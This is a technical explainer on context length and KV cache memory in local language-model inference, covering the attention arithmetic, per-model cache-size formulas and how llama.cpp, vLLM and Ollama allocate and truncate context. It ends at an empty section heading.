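# Context length and the KV cache in local inference, and why a longer context does not guarantee good answers

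## What are a context window and a KV cache?

A language model's context window is the amount of text, including both prompt and answer, that it can take into account at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores what it has computed for earlier tokens in the KV cache (K for keys, V for values) so that it doesn't have to process them again for each new token of its answer. The cache sits in the computer's memory alongside the model and grows with the text. Users of online chatbots don't have to manage this memory, but on a home computer the cache and the model have to share a few gigabytes.

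A model may not answer well about a long document even if the document fits in memory. People use "context length" to refer to both the fit and the quality of the answers, as well as several other things. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. The list for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each revise them. It then uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every entry on the list. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

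Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, and an attention part, which passes information from one token to another. A model can therefore use the other tokens in its context only through attention.

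For each token, the attention part multiplies the vector by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens. The better a key matches, the more of the value that belongs to it enters the result. As a formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the sum of these values over the row, which turns the row into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the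 softmax into a region where training makes almost no progress.

Models that write text also use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The layer sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The small invented example below uses d = 4, with value vectors of only two numbers to keep the sums short.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
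|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| chase | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| mice | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The query of "mice" has dot products 4, 0 and 2 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax turns these into the weights 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The result for "mice" is 0.67·(1, 0) + 0.09·(0, 1) + 0.24·(1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33). For "chase", only the first two keys count. The scores are 1 and 0.5, which give the weights 0.62 and 0.38 and the result (0.62, 0.38). For "cats", only its own key counts, so the result is its own value, (1, 0).

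A real layer does this many times in parallel, in attention heads that each have their own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads in each layer and keys of 64 numbers. The example used below is Qwen3 14B, which has 14.8 billion parameters and 40 layers. Each layer has 40 query heads but only 8 KV heads, the parts that store keys and values. Five query heads share each KV head, which is called grouped-query attention. Each token therefore leaves behind 40 × 8 = 320 keys and 320 values. Every layer of Qwen3 looks back over the entire window, but some models also use sliding-window layers, which look back only a fixed number of tokens. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses them for 24 of its 32 layers.

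### Why the old keys and values can stay

Suppose the model adds a fourth token, "daily". It computes a query, a key and a value for the new token, and one new row of attention weights. The other rows don't change. "Chase" still cannot attend to "daily", so its result is still (0.62, 0.38). The next layer computes its key and value for "chase" from that result, so those stay the same too, and the same is true in every later layer.

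Old queries aren't needed again, because each query is used only for its own token's row. In *What are KV caches really?*, Lockwood (2026) explains that the old keys and values are worth storing because they never change and every later step needs them. Raschka builds a KV cache in readable code in *Understanding and Coding the KV Cache in LLMs from Scratch*.

The software can reuse cached keys and values only while the earlier text stays the same. If a user edits a sentence in the middle of a prompt, the software has to recompute the keys and values of the tokens after it, because they depend on the edited text. Moving a passage has a similar effect because most current models also encode a token's position in its key, using a rotation called RoPE.

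Without a cache, the model would have to run the whole text through all its layers for each new token. In *KV Cache*, leerob gives the example of a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer. The model would process 1,000 tokens to produce the first new token, 1,001 for the second, and so on up to 1,099, for a total of about 105,000 token computations. With a cache, it processes the prompt once and then one token per step, for a total of about 1,100.

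Even with the cache, the length of the text affects speed. Each new token still attends to everything before it, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PolarKV*, so the model has to compare the new query with every stored key. The cache also uses memory. How much depends on the number of tokens, layers and KV heads, and on the precision of the stored numbers.

### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model reads the prompt and fills the KV cache before any output appears. During decode, it writes the answer token by token.

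In prefill all the tokens are known in advance, so the processor can work on thousands of them in parallel. Lockwood describes this phase as limited by computing power. Long prompts are costly here because each token has to look at all earlier ones, so that the work of full attention grows with the square of the length. The University of Virginia's *A Lecture Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives the ratio for 128K tokens against 4K: the text is 32 times as long and the attention computation 1,024 times as large. (The feed-forward part grows only in proportion to the text, so the total wait rises by less than that.)

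During decode, the processor calculates only one set of keys and values for each new token, but it has to read the entire cache from memory, which is why Lockwood calls decode limited by memory bandwidth. On a machine with one user, reading the model's weights matters at least as much as reading the cache while the text is short. At four bits per parameter, the 14.8 billion parameters of Qwen3 14B take up about 7.4 GB, and the processor reads all of them for every token it generates. As the conversation grows, the processor also has more cache to read.

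### What local inference involves

Running a model locally requires a model file, a program to run it, and enough memory for the model and its cache.

The file contains the weights, which the developer of an open-weight model publishes for anyone to download. Other groups often convert and compress them, as Unsloth did for *Qwen3 32B GGUF*. GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, and "Q4" in the file's label means that most weights take up roughly four bits each. The program, called the runtime, loads the weights, splits the text into tokens, runs the layers and manages the KV cache. llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio are common on personal machines. vLLM was designed for servers but also runs on a single machine, and its *Qwen3 14B* recipe includes instructions for processors without a graphics card.

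Memory is usually the main constraint. A graphics card has its own fast but limited memory, and generation slows sharply when weights or cache overflow into ordinary system memory. Some computers, including recent Apple ones, instead have unified memory, which the main processor and graphics processor share. LM Studio's *qwen3-14b* page lists 8 GB as the minimum system memory for Qwen3 14B. Four-bit weights would take up 7.4 GB of that before the first token enters the cache, so the minimum doesn't show how long a text will fit.

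### Five lengths under one name

When someone runs Qwen3 14B in Ollama on a 16 GB graphics card and asks a question about a document of a few pages, at least five numbers could be taken as the model's "context length".

| Length | Meaning | Qwen3 14B in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained length | The longest sequences the model saw in training, including any long-context stage | 32,768 tokens |
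| Declared limit | The maximum in the model's configuration or model card | 131,072 tokens with YaRN, 32,768 without |
| Allocated context | The tokens for which the runtime reserves or permits cache space | 4,096 tokens |
| Used context | The tokens in the cache at a given moment | 3,500 tokens |
| Effective length | The longest input at which the model still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task | 64K tokens on the RULER benchmark |

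The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the trained length. Alibaba's Qwen team first trained the models on about 35 trillion tokens, in sequences of 4,096. A final stage used sequences of 32,768 but only hundreds of billions of tokens, so long sequences made up a small part of the training, perhaps one to three percent.

The declared limit is four times as high. The model card, which OpenPipe's *Qwen3 14B Instruct* repeats, gives 32,768 tokens "natively" and 131,072 with YaRN, a method that stretches the position encoding when the model runs. The technical report's overview lists only "128K", which doesn't show whether the model was trained at that length. Llama 3 has the same declared limit, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained those models on sequences of up to 128K tokens in the final stages, so the trained length matches the limit.

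The runtime's own setting, rather than either number, determines how much context it sets aside. According to Ollama's *Context length* page, the default is 4k tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, 32k on those with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k above that. Stanford's guide for users of its Sherlock computing cluster warns that the 4k default applies regardless of the model's native context size. LM Studio gives the same model 32k by default. So the user in the example has room for 4,096 tokens until they change a setting, although the model's declared limit is 131,072.

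The context window has to hold the answer as well as the question, as Docker's *Configuration options* explains for its own model runner. In a 4,096-token window, if the document and the question take up 3,000 tokens and the model has written 500, the used context is 3,500 tokens and 596 remain. In Qwen3's thinking mode, the model also uses some of the window to write out its reasoning before it answers.

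Effective length is the only one of the five that has to be measured, since the others can be looked up in a configuration file or read off a running program. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun et al., 2024) tests models on 13 synthetic tasks, such as finding several numbers hidden in a long text or listing its most frequent words, with 500 examples of each task at every tested length from 4K to 128K. It counts a length as effective if the average score exceeds 85.6 percent, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4K. In the Qwen team's own RULER test, with YaRN switched on and thinking mode off, Qwen3 14B scored 96.1 at 32K, 94.0 at 64K and 85.1 at 128K. By this threshold its effective length is 64K, twice its trained length. It missed 128K by half a point, but so small a gap means little, especially when the threshold is a convention. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B for 128K, but *RULER* put its effective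 length at 32K, a quarter of its trained length.

The choice of task can matter more than any of this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for the smaller Qwen3 4B on two tests at 32K tokens. The model scores 99.2 percent on a test where it has to find several values that share a key. On NoLiMa it scores 4.0 percent, down from 30.6 percent at 4K. *NOLIMA* (2025) introduced that test because many older ones let a model succeed by matching words. Its questions share hardly any words with the passages that answer them, so the model has to connect the two by association. An effective length therefore means very little unless the task and threshold are given with it.

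The user with the 16 GB card could buy one with more memory and raise the allocated context from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 or more, but the model's weights and training would stay the same. Which of the five lengths depend on memory?

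## How much memory does a context of a given length need?

Of the five lengths, only the allocated context depends directly on memory, and it limits the used context. To find out how many tokens fit in a machine's memory, a user needs to know how many bytes each token adds to the KV cache. For most models, the user can calculate this by multiplication, using three numbers from the configuration file.

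### The formula for full attention

The length of each stored key or value is called the head dimension. With full attention in every layer, the cache for one conversation takes up

bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 at the front stands for the key and the value. The last factor is usually also 2, because most software stores keys and values as 16-bit (2-byte) numbers by default. Many of the factors are powers of two, so the results are simplest to write in KiB (1,024 bytes), MiB (1,024 KiB) and GiB (1,024 MiB, about 7 percent more than a billion bytes).

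*CompKV* (2026) lists 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each token therefore adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers to the cache, which take up 128 KiB at two bytes each. A context of 4,096 tokens needs 512 MiB, and the model's declared limit of 131,072 tokens needs 16 GiB. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 4 GB, so the cache at full length is roughly four times as large as the model.

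Many models have 8 KV heads of dimension 128 in every layer. Each layer then adds 4 KiB per token, and the models differ only in their number of layers:

| Model | Layers | Cache per token | Cache at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 112 KiB | 3.5 GiB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 128 KiB | 4 GiB |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 144 KiB | 4.5 GiB |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 160 KiB | 5 GiB |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 256 KiB | 8 GiB |
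| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 320 KiB | 10 GiB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 504 KiB | 15.75 GiB |

Parameter count is a poor guide to cache size. Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as the 8B model but needs only four times as much cache, because much of its extra size comes from wider layers. Small models can need a lot of cache for their size. Qwen3 1.7B has about an eighth of the parameters of Qwen3 14B but needs 70 percent as much cache.

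The most common mistake with the formula is to count query heads instead of KV heads. Configuration files list both, typically as `num_attention_heads` and `num_key_value_heads`. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads, so using the wrong entry gives 512 KiB per token and 64 GiB at full length, four times too much. For Qwen3 14B, the result is five times too large. *KV Cache Sizing*, a guide from the storage company MinIO, warns that some references leave out one of the two factors of 2 and get half the right number.

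The head dimension does not always equal the width of the model's vectors divided by the number of query heads, though people often calculate it that way. The formula works for Llama 3.1 8B, where 4,096 / 32 = 128. A configuration file for Google's Gemma 3 27B on Hugging Face lists a width of 5,376 and 32 query heads, which would give 168, but sets the head dimension to 128.

### A check on a 12 GB card

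The Stack Sentinel's *Local LLMs on 12 GB of VRAM* allows a comparison with real allocations. In November 2026 the site ran three models with llama.cpp on an NVIDIA RTX 4070 SUPER and recorded how much of the card's memory the program asked for. The totals include the weights, the cache and the compute buffer, which is working space for intermediate results. The site counts a GB as 1,024 MiB, so its figures are in GiB. These are the results with a 16-bit cache:

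| Model (file size) | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens | Measured growth, 4,096 to 32,768 | Growth by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B (1.2 GB) | 1.8 GB | 3.1 GB | 4.9 GB | 3.1 GB | 3.06 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B (6.7 GB) | 7.8 GB | 8.0 GB | 8.2 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.44 GB |
| Qwen3 14B (8.4 GB) | 9.0 GB | 10.9 GB | 13.4 GB | 4.4 GB | 4.38 GB |

The growth is a better test than the totals, because the weights are the same at both lengths and drop out of the difference. For Qwen3 14B, 28,672 additional tokens at 160 KiB each should take up 4.38 GB, and the allocation rose by 4.4 GB. Counting query heads would have predicted a rise of almost 22 GB. The close match also means that the compute buffer hardly changed with the length of the context. (Gemma's small growth comes from a different kind of layer, which needs an adjustment to the formula.)

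The largest allocation, 13.4 GB, didn't fit on the card. The CUDA runtime, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its cards, and the Windows desktop used 0.75 GB, which left 11.24 GB. A user can work out the limit in advance. At 4,096 tokens, the cache of Qwen3 14B takes up about 0.6 GB of the 9.0 GB total, so everything else needs 8.4 GB. That leaves 2.8 GB of the 11.24 GB for the cache, enough for about 18,000 tokens. In the test, 16,384 tokens did fit and 32,768 did not. With an 8-bit cache, the longer context needed 11.0 GB and just fit.

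An allocation of 13.4 GB fits on the 16 GB card from the earlier example, so that user could raise the setting from 4,096 tokens to the trained length of 32,768. The declared limit of 131,072 tokens would not fit, since the cache alone would need 20 GiB.

The Stack Sentinel's speed measurements fit these calculations, since decode speed depends on how much data the processor has to read. At 16,384 tokens, Qwen3 1.7B has 1.75 GB of cache and 1.2 GB of weights, and it ran 55 percent slower than with an empty context. Qwen3 14B has 2.5 GB of cache but 8.4 GB of weights, and it slowed by 21 percent, while Gemma 4 12B slowed by 8 percent.

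### Designs with smaller caches

Model developers have found a way to reduce nearly every factor in the formula.

Grouped-query attention lowers the number of KV heads. In the original transformer and Meta's first Llama models, every attention head had its own keys and values. Llama 1 65B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which comes to 2.5 MiB per token according to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a company blog post. Llama 2 70B, released in the same year as Llama 1, also has 80 layers, but groups of eight query heads share one KV head, so its cache is an eighth of the size, or 320 KiB per token. At 32,768 tokens, that is 10 GiB instead of 80 GiB. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives faster inference and smaller caches as reasons for keeping 8 KV heads in the next generation.

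Multi-head latent attention stores one short "latent" vector per token in each layer instead of full keys and values. A learned matrix compresses the token's vector into this latent vector, which all the heads share, and further matrices recover each head's keys and values from it. Each layer also stores a small separate key that carries the token's position. In DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the latent vector has 512 numbers and the position key has 64. These 576 numbers replace the usual 2 × KV heads × head dimension, which comes to 2,048 in Llama 3.1 8B. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 69 KiB per token, less than half as much as Qwen3 14B, although it has 671 billion parameters.

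Sliding-window layers limit the number of tokens kept in the cache. A layer that looks back only 1,024 tokens does not need older keys and values, so the software can discard them. For such a layer, the token count in the formula never exceeds the window size, so the user has to calculate memory separately for sliding-window and full-attention layers, then add the results. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pattern of five sliding-window layers followed by one global layer, which has full attention, and most Gemma 4 models keep this pattern.

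*Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) notes that 40 of the 48 layers in Gemma 4 12B have a window of 1,024 tokens, so only the other eight keep adding to the cache as the text grows. According to code on docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, these eight layers have a single KV head of dimension 512. The cache therefore grows by 2 × 8 × 1 × 512 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 KiB, per token, a tenth of the figure for Qwen3 14B. Over 28,672 tokens it grows by 0.44 GiB, which explains why the allocation on the 12 GB card rose only from 7.8 to 8.2 GB.

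Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, measured the cache of the larger Gemma 4 31B on its own, using vLLM. This model has 50 sliding-window layers with 16 KV heads of dimension 256 and 10 global layers with 4 KV heads of dimension 512. Worked out separately, the two parts are:

- Sliding-window layers: 2 × 50 × 16 × 256 × 2 bytes = 800 KiB per token, but only for the last 1,024 tokens, so at most 800 MiB.
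- Global layers: 2 × 10 × 4 × 512 × 2 bytes = 80 KiB per token, for the whole text.

At 32,768 tokens the formula gives 3.28 GiB, and Bainsla measured 3.29 GiB. At twice that length the formula gives 5.78 GiB, and the measurement was 5.79 GiB. If all 60 layers kept every token, the shorter context would need 27.5 GiB. The saving appears only once the text is long enough to fill the windows. Until then, each new token adds 880 KiB, more than five times as much as in Qwen3 14B.

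Online calculators don't always account for sliding windows. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* assumes that every layer of a sliding-window model keeps the whole text, though according to its notes, software that discards old entries can use less memory. MinIO's guide lists 72 KiB per token for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but adds that half of the model's layers use sliding windows. Once the text is longer than the window, memory use should therefore grow by 36 KiB per token.

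Gemma 4 also reduces the factor of 2 at the front of the formula. In the global layers of the 12B and larger models, the value is the normalized output of the key matrix. The key is the same vector multiplied by fixed weights, with a quarter of its entries rotated according to position. The software could therefore store the value's 512 numbers and only the key's 128 rotated numbers, for a total of 640 instead of 1,024. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this reduction of up to 37.5 percent.

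Users may not get this saving, because it depends on the software they run. Bainsla found that the open serving engines in the comparison still stored a full key and a full value. The growth on the 12 GB card also fits 1,024 numbers better than 640, which would have added only 0.27 GB. When Bainsla modified vLLM to store the shorter rows, the cache of Gemma 4 31B fell from 3.29 to 2.46 GiB at 32K tokens and from 5.79 to 4.13 GiB at 64K.

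The memory that linear-attention layers keep for the context does not grow with its length. Each head has a fixed-size matrix S instead of a growing list of keys and values. In the simplest version, the layer adds the product of each new token's value and key to the matrix (S ← S + v·kᵀ) and computes the output for a query q as S·q. The output is a sum of all the earlier values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is attention without the softmax. The drawback is that a long text has to fit into the same size of matrix as a short text.

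Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use a refined version, Gated DeltaNet, which also lets old content fade and corrects what the matrix already holds for a key. *ArchSpace* (2026), a paper on recording research into model architectures, describes a repeating pattern of three such layers followed by one full-attention layer, so only a quarter of the layers add to the cache as the text grows. In its 2.64-billion-parameter version, a Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, which take up 1 MiB at 16 bits. A full-attention layer in the same model adds 2 KiB per token, so it takes up more memory than the Gated DeltaNet layer once the text exceeds 512 tokens.

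A model can also reduce the count by storing fewer entries than there are tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, using a weighted sum whose weights the model computes from the tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time, and others merge many more. Every layer also keeps a small sliding window of recent tokens unmerged, because a token can't attend to the merged entry for its own block. DeepSeek estimates that, for a context of one million tokens, the resulting cache is about 2 percent of the size of the cache in an ordinary model with 8 KV heads of dimension 128.

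Some of these layers also use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of the earlier entries. This reduces computation but does not in itself save cache memory, because the next token may need a different selection. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to outdated records in a cache, and they point out that this frees no storage either.

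The number of layers in the formula also shrinks if several layers share one cache. Google's two smallest Gemma 4 models do this, E2B in 20 of its 35 layers and E4B in 18 of its 42. For an 8-bit cache at 32K tokens, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives a size of only 0.05 GB for E2B and 0.14 GB for E4B.

### 890 bytes per token

DeepSeek combined most of these ideas in a model it released in September 2026. Its paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, or about 890 MB for a million tokens, and gives enough detail to reconstruct the figure.

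The model has 40 layers. The first two have only a sliding window, and the other 38 also attend to the whole text. Of these, 18 form three groups of six, and each group shares one cache with one entry per two tokens. The last 20 layers share a single cache with one entry per token. The model therefore stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries for each token, while Qwen3 14B, also with 40 layers, stores 40.

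Each entry is small as well. It consists of one vector of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value. At four bits per number this takes up 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes for scaling factors that the four-bit format needs. For every entry the model also keeps a second, shorter key of 128 numbers, which it uses to select the 512 entries that a token attends to. This key takes up 64 bytes plus 4 for scaling. The total is

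2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

Each of the 40 entries in Qwen3 14B takes up 4,096 bytes. DeepSeek's model has a sixteenth as many entries, and each is less than a tenth of the size. The Qwen3 design would need about 164 GB for a million tokens. The 890-byte figure for DeepSeek's model excludes the sliding windows, but these cover only 128 tokens per layer and add a few megabytes in total at any context length.

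three.dev remarks that 890 MB would fit on virtually any graphics card of the past decade. That is true of the cache, but the model has 552 billion parameters in its main part and another 196 billion in lookup tables. At four bits per parameter, the main part alone would take up 276 GB. On a home computer the weights would be the obstacle to running this model, and its context would hardly matter.

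### What the formula leaves out

The weights usually make up the largest remaining part. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but according to Raschka's notes on the calculator, all the experts stay in memory, so the user has to plan for the size of the whole model. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the active part takes up 2.8 GB in a four-bit version and the whole model 16.2 GB.

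The compute buffer and the operating system also take up memory. On the 12 GB card, Gemma 4 12B needed 7.8 GB at 4,096 tokens, although its file is only 6.7 GB and its global layers need 64 MiB of cache at that length. The sliding-window layers and the compute buffer account for most of the difference. Adding only the file size and the cache that grows with context length would underestimate the total by about 1 GB.

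Memory use can also peak while the model reads the prompt. In Bainsla's test, a 32K-token request to Gemma 4 31B used 3.29 GiB during decode, but about 6.4 GiB during prefill. vLLM processed the prompt in large pieces, and the sliding-window layers had to hold up to about 5,000 tokens each until it had finished. Other programs may handle the windows differently.

The formula covers a single conversation. Parallel conversations share the weights, but each has its own cache, so MinIO's guide multiplies the result by the number of requests that run at once. With Llama 3.1 8B, four conversations of 32,768 tokens each need 16 GiB of cache in total, as much as one conversation at the model's full length. This can happen even with only one chat open, for example when a coding assistant sends several requests to a local model in parallel.

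### Equal caches, unequal accuracy

For a given context length, the size of the KV cache depends on the model's architecture and how the software stores the numbers. The formula doesn't include the model's training or the task, so the result doesn't show how well the model can use the text.

Two of Google's models use the same amount of cache memory per token but score very differently on a long-context benchmark. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, of which 10 are global, with 16 KV heads of dimension 128. Gemma 4 31B also has 10 global layers, with 4 KV heads of dimension 512. Heads times dimension is 2,048 in both, so with full keys and values each cache grows by 80 KiB per token, to 10 GiB at 131,072 tokens, plus a fixed part for the sliding windows. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives Gemma 3 27B 66.0 percent and Gemma 4 31B 96.4 percent on the RULER benchmark at 128K tokens. The models differ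 in training and several other respects, so the comparison doesn't show what raised the score, but it can't have been memory per token. Gemma 4 12B scores 91.2 percent on the same test with a fifth of the cache.

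## What does local software do when you set the context length?

The context-length setting in a local program controls how much cache the program reserves or permits. Depending on the program and its other options, a user who enters 32,768 may get one conversation of that length or four conversations of 8,192 tokens each.

### From the setting to the cache in llama.cpp

In llama.cpp's server, the `--ctx-size` option sets the context length. Its default is 0, according to Debian's August 2026 manual page for *llama-server*. When the value is 0, the code in *llama-context.cpp* uses the context length stored in the model file. The code calls this number the training context, but it can differ from the length used in training. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, llama.cpp reads a context length of 40,960 tokens from the file, although the Qwen team trained the model on sequences of at most 32,768.

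The default of 0 in llama.cpp dates from 15 December 2025, according to the release notes for b7895. An older Debian manual page still lists 4,096, and older guides to the program may too.

A long context set by the model file could easily need more memory than the machine has, so the same change introduced automatic fitting. The `--fit` option, on by default, tries to leave 1,024 MiB free on each graphics card and never reduces the context below 4,096 tokens. *Automation for GPU layers, tensor split, tensor overrides, and context size*, by JohannesGaessler, the developer who wrote the feature, describes the steps. llama.cpp first makes virtual test allocations to see whether everything fits. If not, it shortens the context, and if that isn't enough, it moves parts of the model to system memory. Automatic fitting doesn't change a context length that the user has entered.

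In an example log from llama.cpp's *fit-params*, a 16-bit version of Qwen3 30B-A3B needed 61,807 MiB with its full context, but the card had only 24,077 MiB free. llama.cpp first cut the context from 40,960 to 4,096 tokens, which saved 3,456 MiB. The remaining 4,096 tokens took up 384 MiB, or 96 KiB each, which matches the saving for the 36,864 tokens removed. This was less than a tenth of the missing memory, so llama.cpp also moved weights from 34 of the 48 layers to system memory. Anyone who prefers a long context and a somewhat slower model has to set the length explicitly.

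The safety margin also matters on small cards. One GiB holds the KV cache for about 6,500 tokens with Qwen3 14B. On the 12 GB card from the previous section, keeping that 1 GiB free would leave room for about 12,000 tokens instead of 18,000.

llama.cpp rounds the chosen context length up to a multiple of 256 and creates the cache before any prompt arrives. The server can divide this cache between several conversations, each in its own "slot". In November 2025, *server : support unified cache across slots* (ggerganov, 2025) made four slots with one shared cache the default. A single conversation can use the whole cache while the other slots are empty. When space runs out, the server clears idle slots first.

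If the user sets the number of slots, the server goes back to dividing the cache into equal parts unless another option prevents it. *Tutorial*, a guide to reusing llama.cpp's cache, gives the example of 1,024 tokens and two slots, which leaves 512 tokens for each. Similarly, a setting of 32,768 with four slots leaves 8,192 tokens per conversation.

Sharing increases memory use for some sliding-window models. A user commenting on ggerganov's change found that the new default increased the sliding-window part of Gemma 3 27B's cache from 624 to 1,872 MiB. These sizes are consistent with storing four 1,024-token windows instead of one, plus a 512-token batch in both cases. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the same part grew only from 18 to 24 MiB.

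A very high setting may not help either. In llama.cpp build 7965, Debian's copy of *server-context.cpp* limits each slot to the context length in the model file and logs a warning. By then, llama.cpp has already reserved cache for the length the user entered, so a single conversation can't use the extra cache.

### vLLM and Ollama

vLLM reserves memory in a different way, called paged allocation. When it starts, it claims a fixed share of the graphics card's memory. It loads the weights, sets aside working space and turns the rest into a pool of small blocks, typically for 16 tokens each. A conversation receives another block whenever it has filled the last one, and its blocks can lie anywhere in the pool because a table records their order. When the request ends, other requests can use the blocks.

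In vLLM, the context length (`--max-model-len`) therefore limits the length of each request, and lowering it doesn't reduce the memory vLLM claims. At startup, vLLM checks that the pool could hold one request of that length. The forum post *vLLM extremely slow / no response with max_model_len=8192 and multi-GPU tensor parallel* describes running Llama 3.1 8B on two 48 GB cards with a limit of 8,192 tokens and a memory share of 90 percent. At 128 KiB per token, the pool would hold roughly half a million tokens, far more than the limit, and 0.4 percent of it was in use, according to the log. Paging is most useful on servers with many conversations of different lengths. For one person at home, the main effect is that vLLM occupies most of the card even during a short chat.

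According to Docker, its model runner allocates 4,096 tokens by default with llama.cpp but uses the model's maximum with vLLM. The `docker model inspect` command shows the model's maximum, not the configured length, so you can't use it to check whether a new setting has taken effect.

Ollama sets its default context length by graphics memory, starting at 4k tokens for machines with less than 24 GiB. Ollama's *FAQ* still lists 4,096 tokens as the default for everyone, which matches the memory-based default only for those machines. For a loaded model, the CONTEXT column in `ollama ps` shows the allocated context.

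Ollama recommends a context length of at least 64,000 tokens for coding tools, agents and web search. Most home graphics cards have less than 24 GiB of memory, and on those cards the default is about a sixteenth of the recommended length. Raising the setting may not be enough, because Qwen3 14B needs about 9.8 GiB of cache for 64,000 tokens, in addition to the memory for its weights.

Users can change the context length with a slider in the app, with the environment variable `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH`, or with the parameter `num_ctx` in a chat session or a program's request. A value set in a chat session lasts only until the session ends. The blog The Autodidacts describes how to keep the value by saving a copy of the model under a new name with the longer context as its default.

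Ollama gives each parallel request the full context length you set, whereas llama.cpp's divided cache splits that length among the requests. With a setting of 2K and four parallel requests, Ollama allocates memory for 8K. By default, it processes one request at a time per model.

### When the text is longer than the allocated context

A prompt may be too long for the context window, or the answer may fill the space the prompt leaves. llama.cpp's server reports both cases by default. Debian's *test_ctx_shift.py*, a test file from the program's source code, checks that an overlong prompt produces an error containing "exceeds the available context size". In streaming mode, older versions could send this error with the HTTP status code for success, until llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* corrected it. If the answer reaches the end of the window, the server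 stops and marks the result as truncated, but a chat program that ignores the mark will show an answer that breaks off without explanation.

According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a chapter of an online course, Ollama shortens a prompt that is too long by removing the oldest messages until the rest fits. It keeps system messages where it can. It returns no error and records the cut only in its debug log, which most users never switch on.

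An earlier version of Ollama, when the default context length was 2,048 tokens, cut a prompt of 8,923 tokens to 2,048, so the model never received 77 percent of the text. The log line showing this is in giocomai's bug report, *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*. From the other numbers in the line, Ollama seems to have kept the first five tokens and the last 2,043. If the prompt was a document followed by a request for a summary, the model would have summarized only the last part of the document.

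Another option is context shift, which lets the model continue writing after the window is full. The code in *server : remove self-extend features*, from an older version of llama.cpp, works as follows:

1. Keep a chosen number of tokens at the beginning.
2. Discard the older half of the remaining tokens.
3. Move the newer half forward to close the gap, and continue.

When a 4,096-token cache is full and only the start marker is kept, llama.cpp's context shift discards 2,047 tokens and moves the other 2,048. It can reuse the moved tokens' keys and values after adjusting the positions encoded in the keys. The number of tokens to keep (`--keep`) is 0 by default, apart from the start marker, so the instructions at the beginning of a conversation are among the first tokens discarded. Context shift is now off by default, and the server disables it for models whose cache doesn't support it.

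Truncation and context shift can both look like forgetfulness to the user. Red Hat's *Context wall* describes a customer-service assistant that asks questions the customer has already answered, or contradicts its own advice from ten minutes earlier. If the software has removed the messages, no model could answer correctly, so these mistakes don't necessarily mean that the model has a poor memory or isn't capable enough for the task. Switching to a larger model may make things worse, because its weights leave less room for the cache.

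Models also overlook information that is still in the window, so you can't tell the cause from a wrong answer alone. Many programs report how many prompt tokens they processed, and if this number stops rising while the conversation gets longer, the software is probably cutting the text. If the same question gets the right answer once the allocated context is large enough to hold the full text, truncation was probably the cause.

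### When memory runs out

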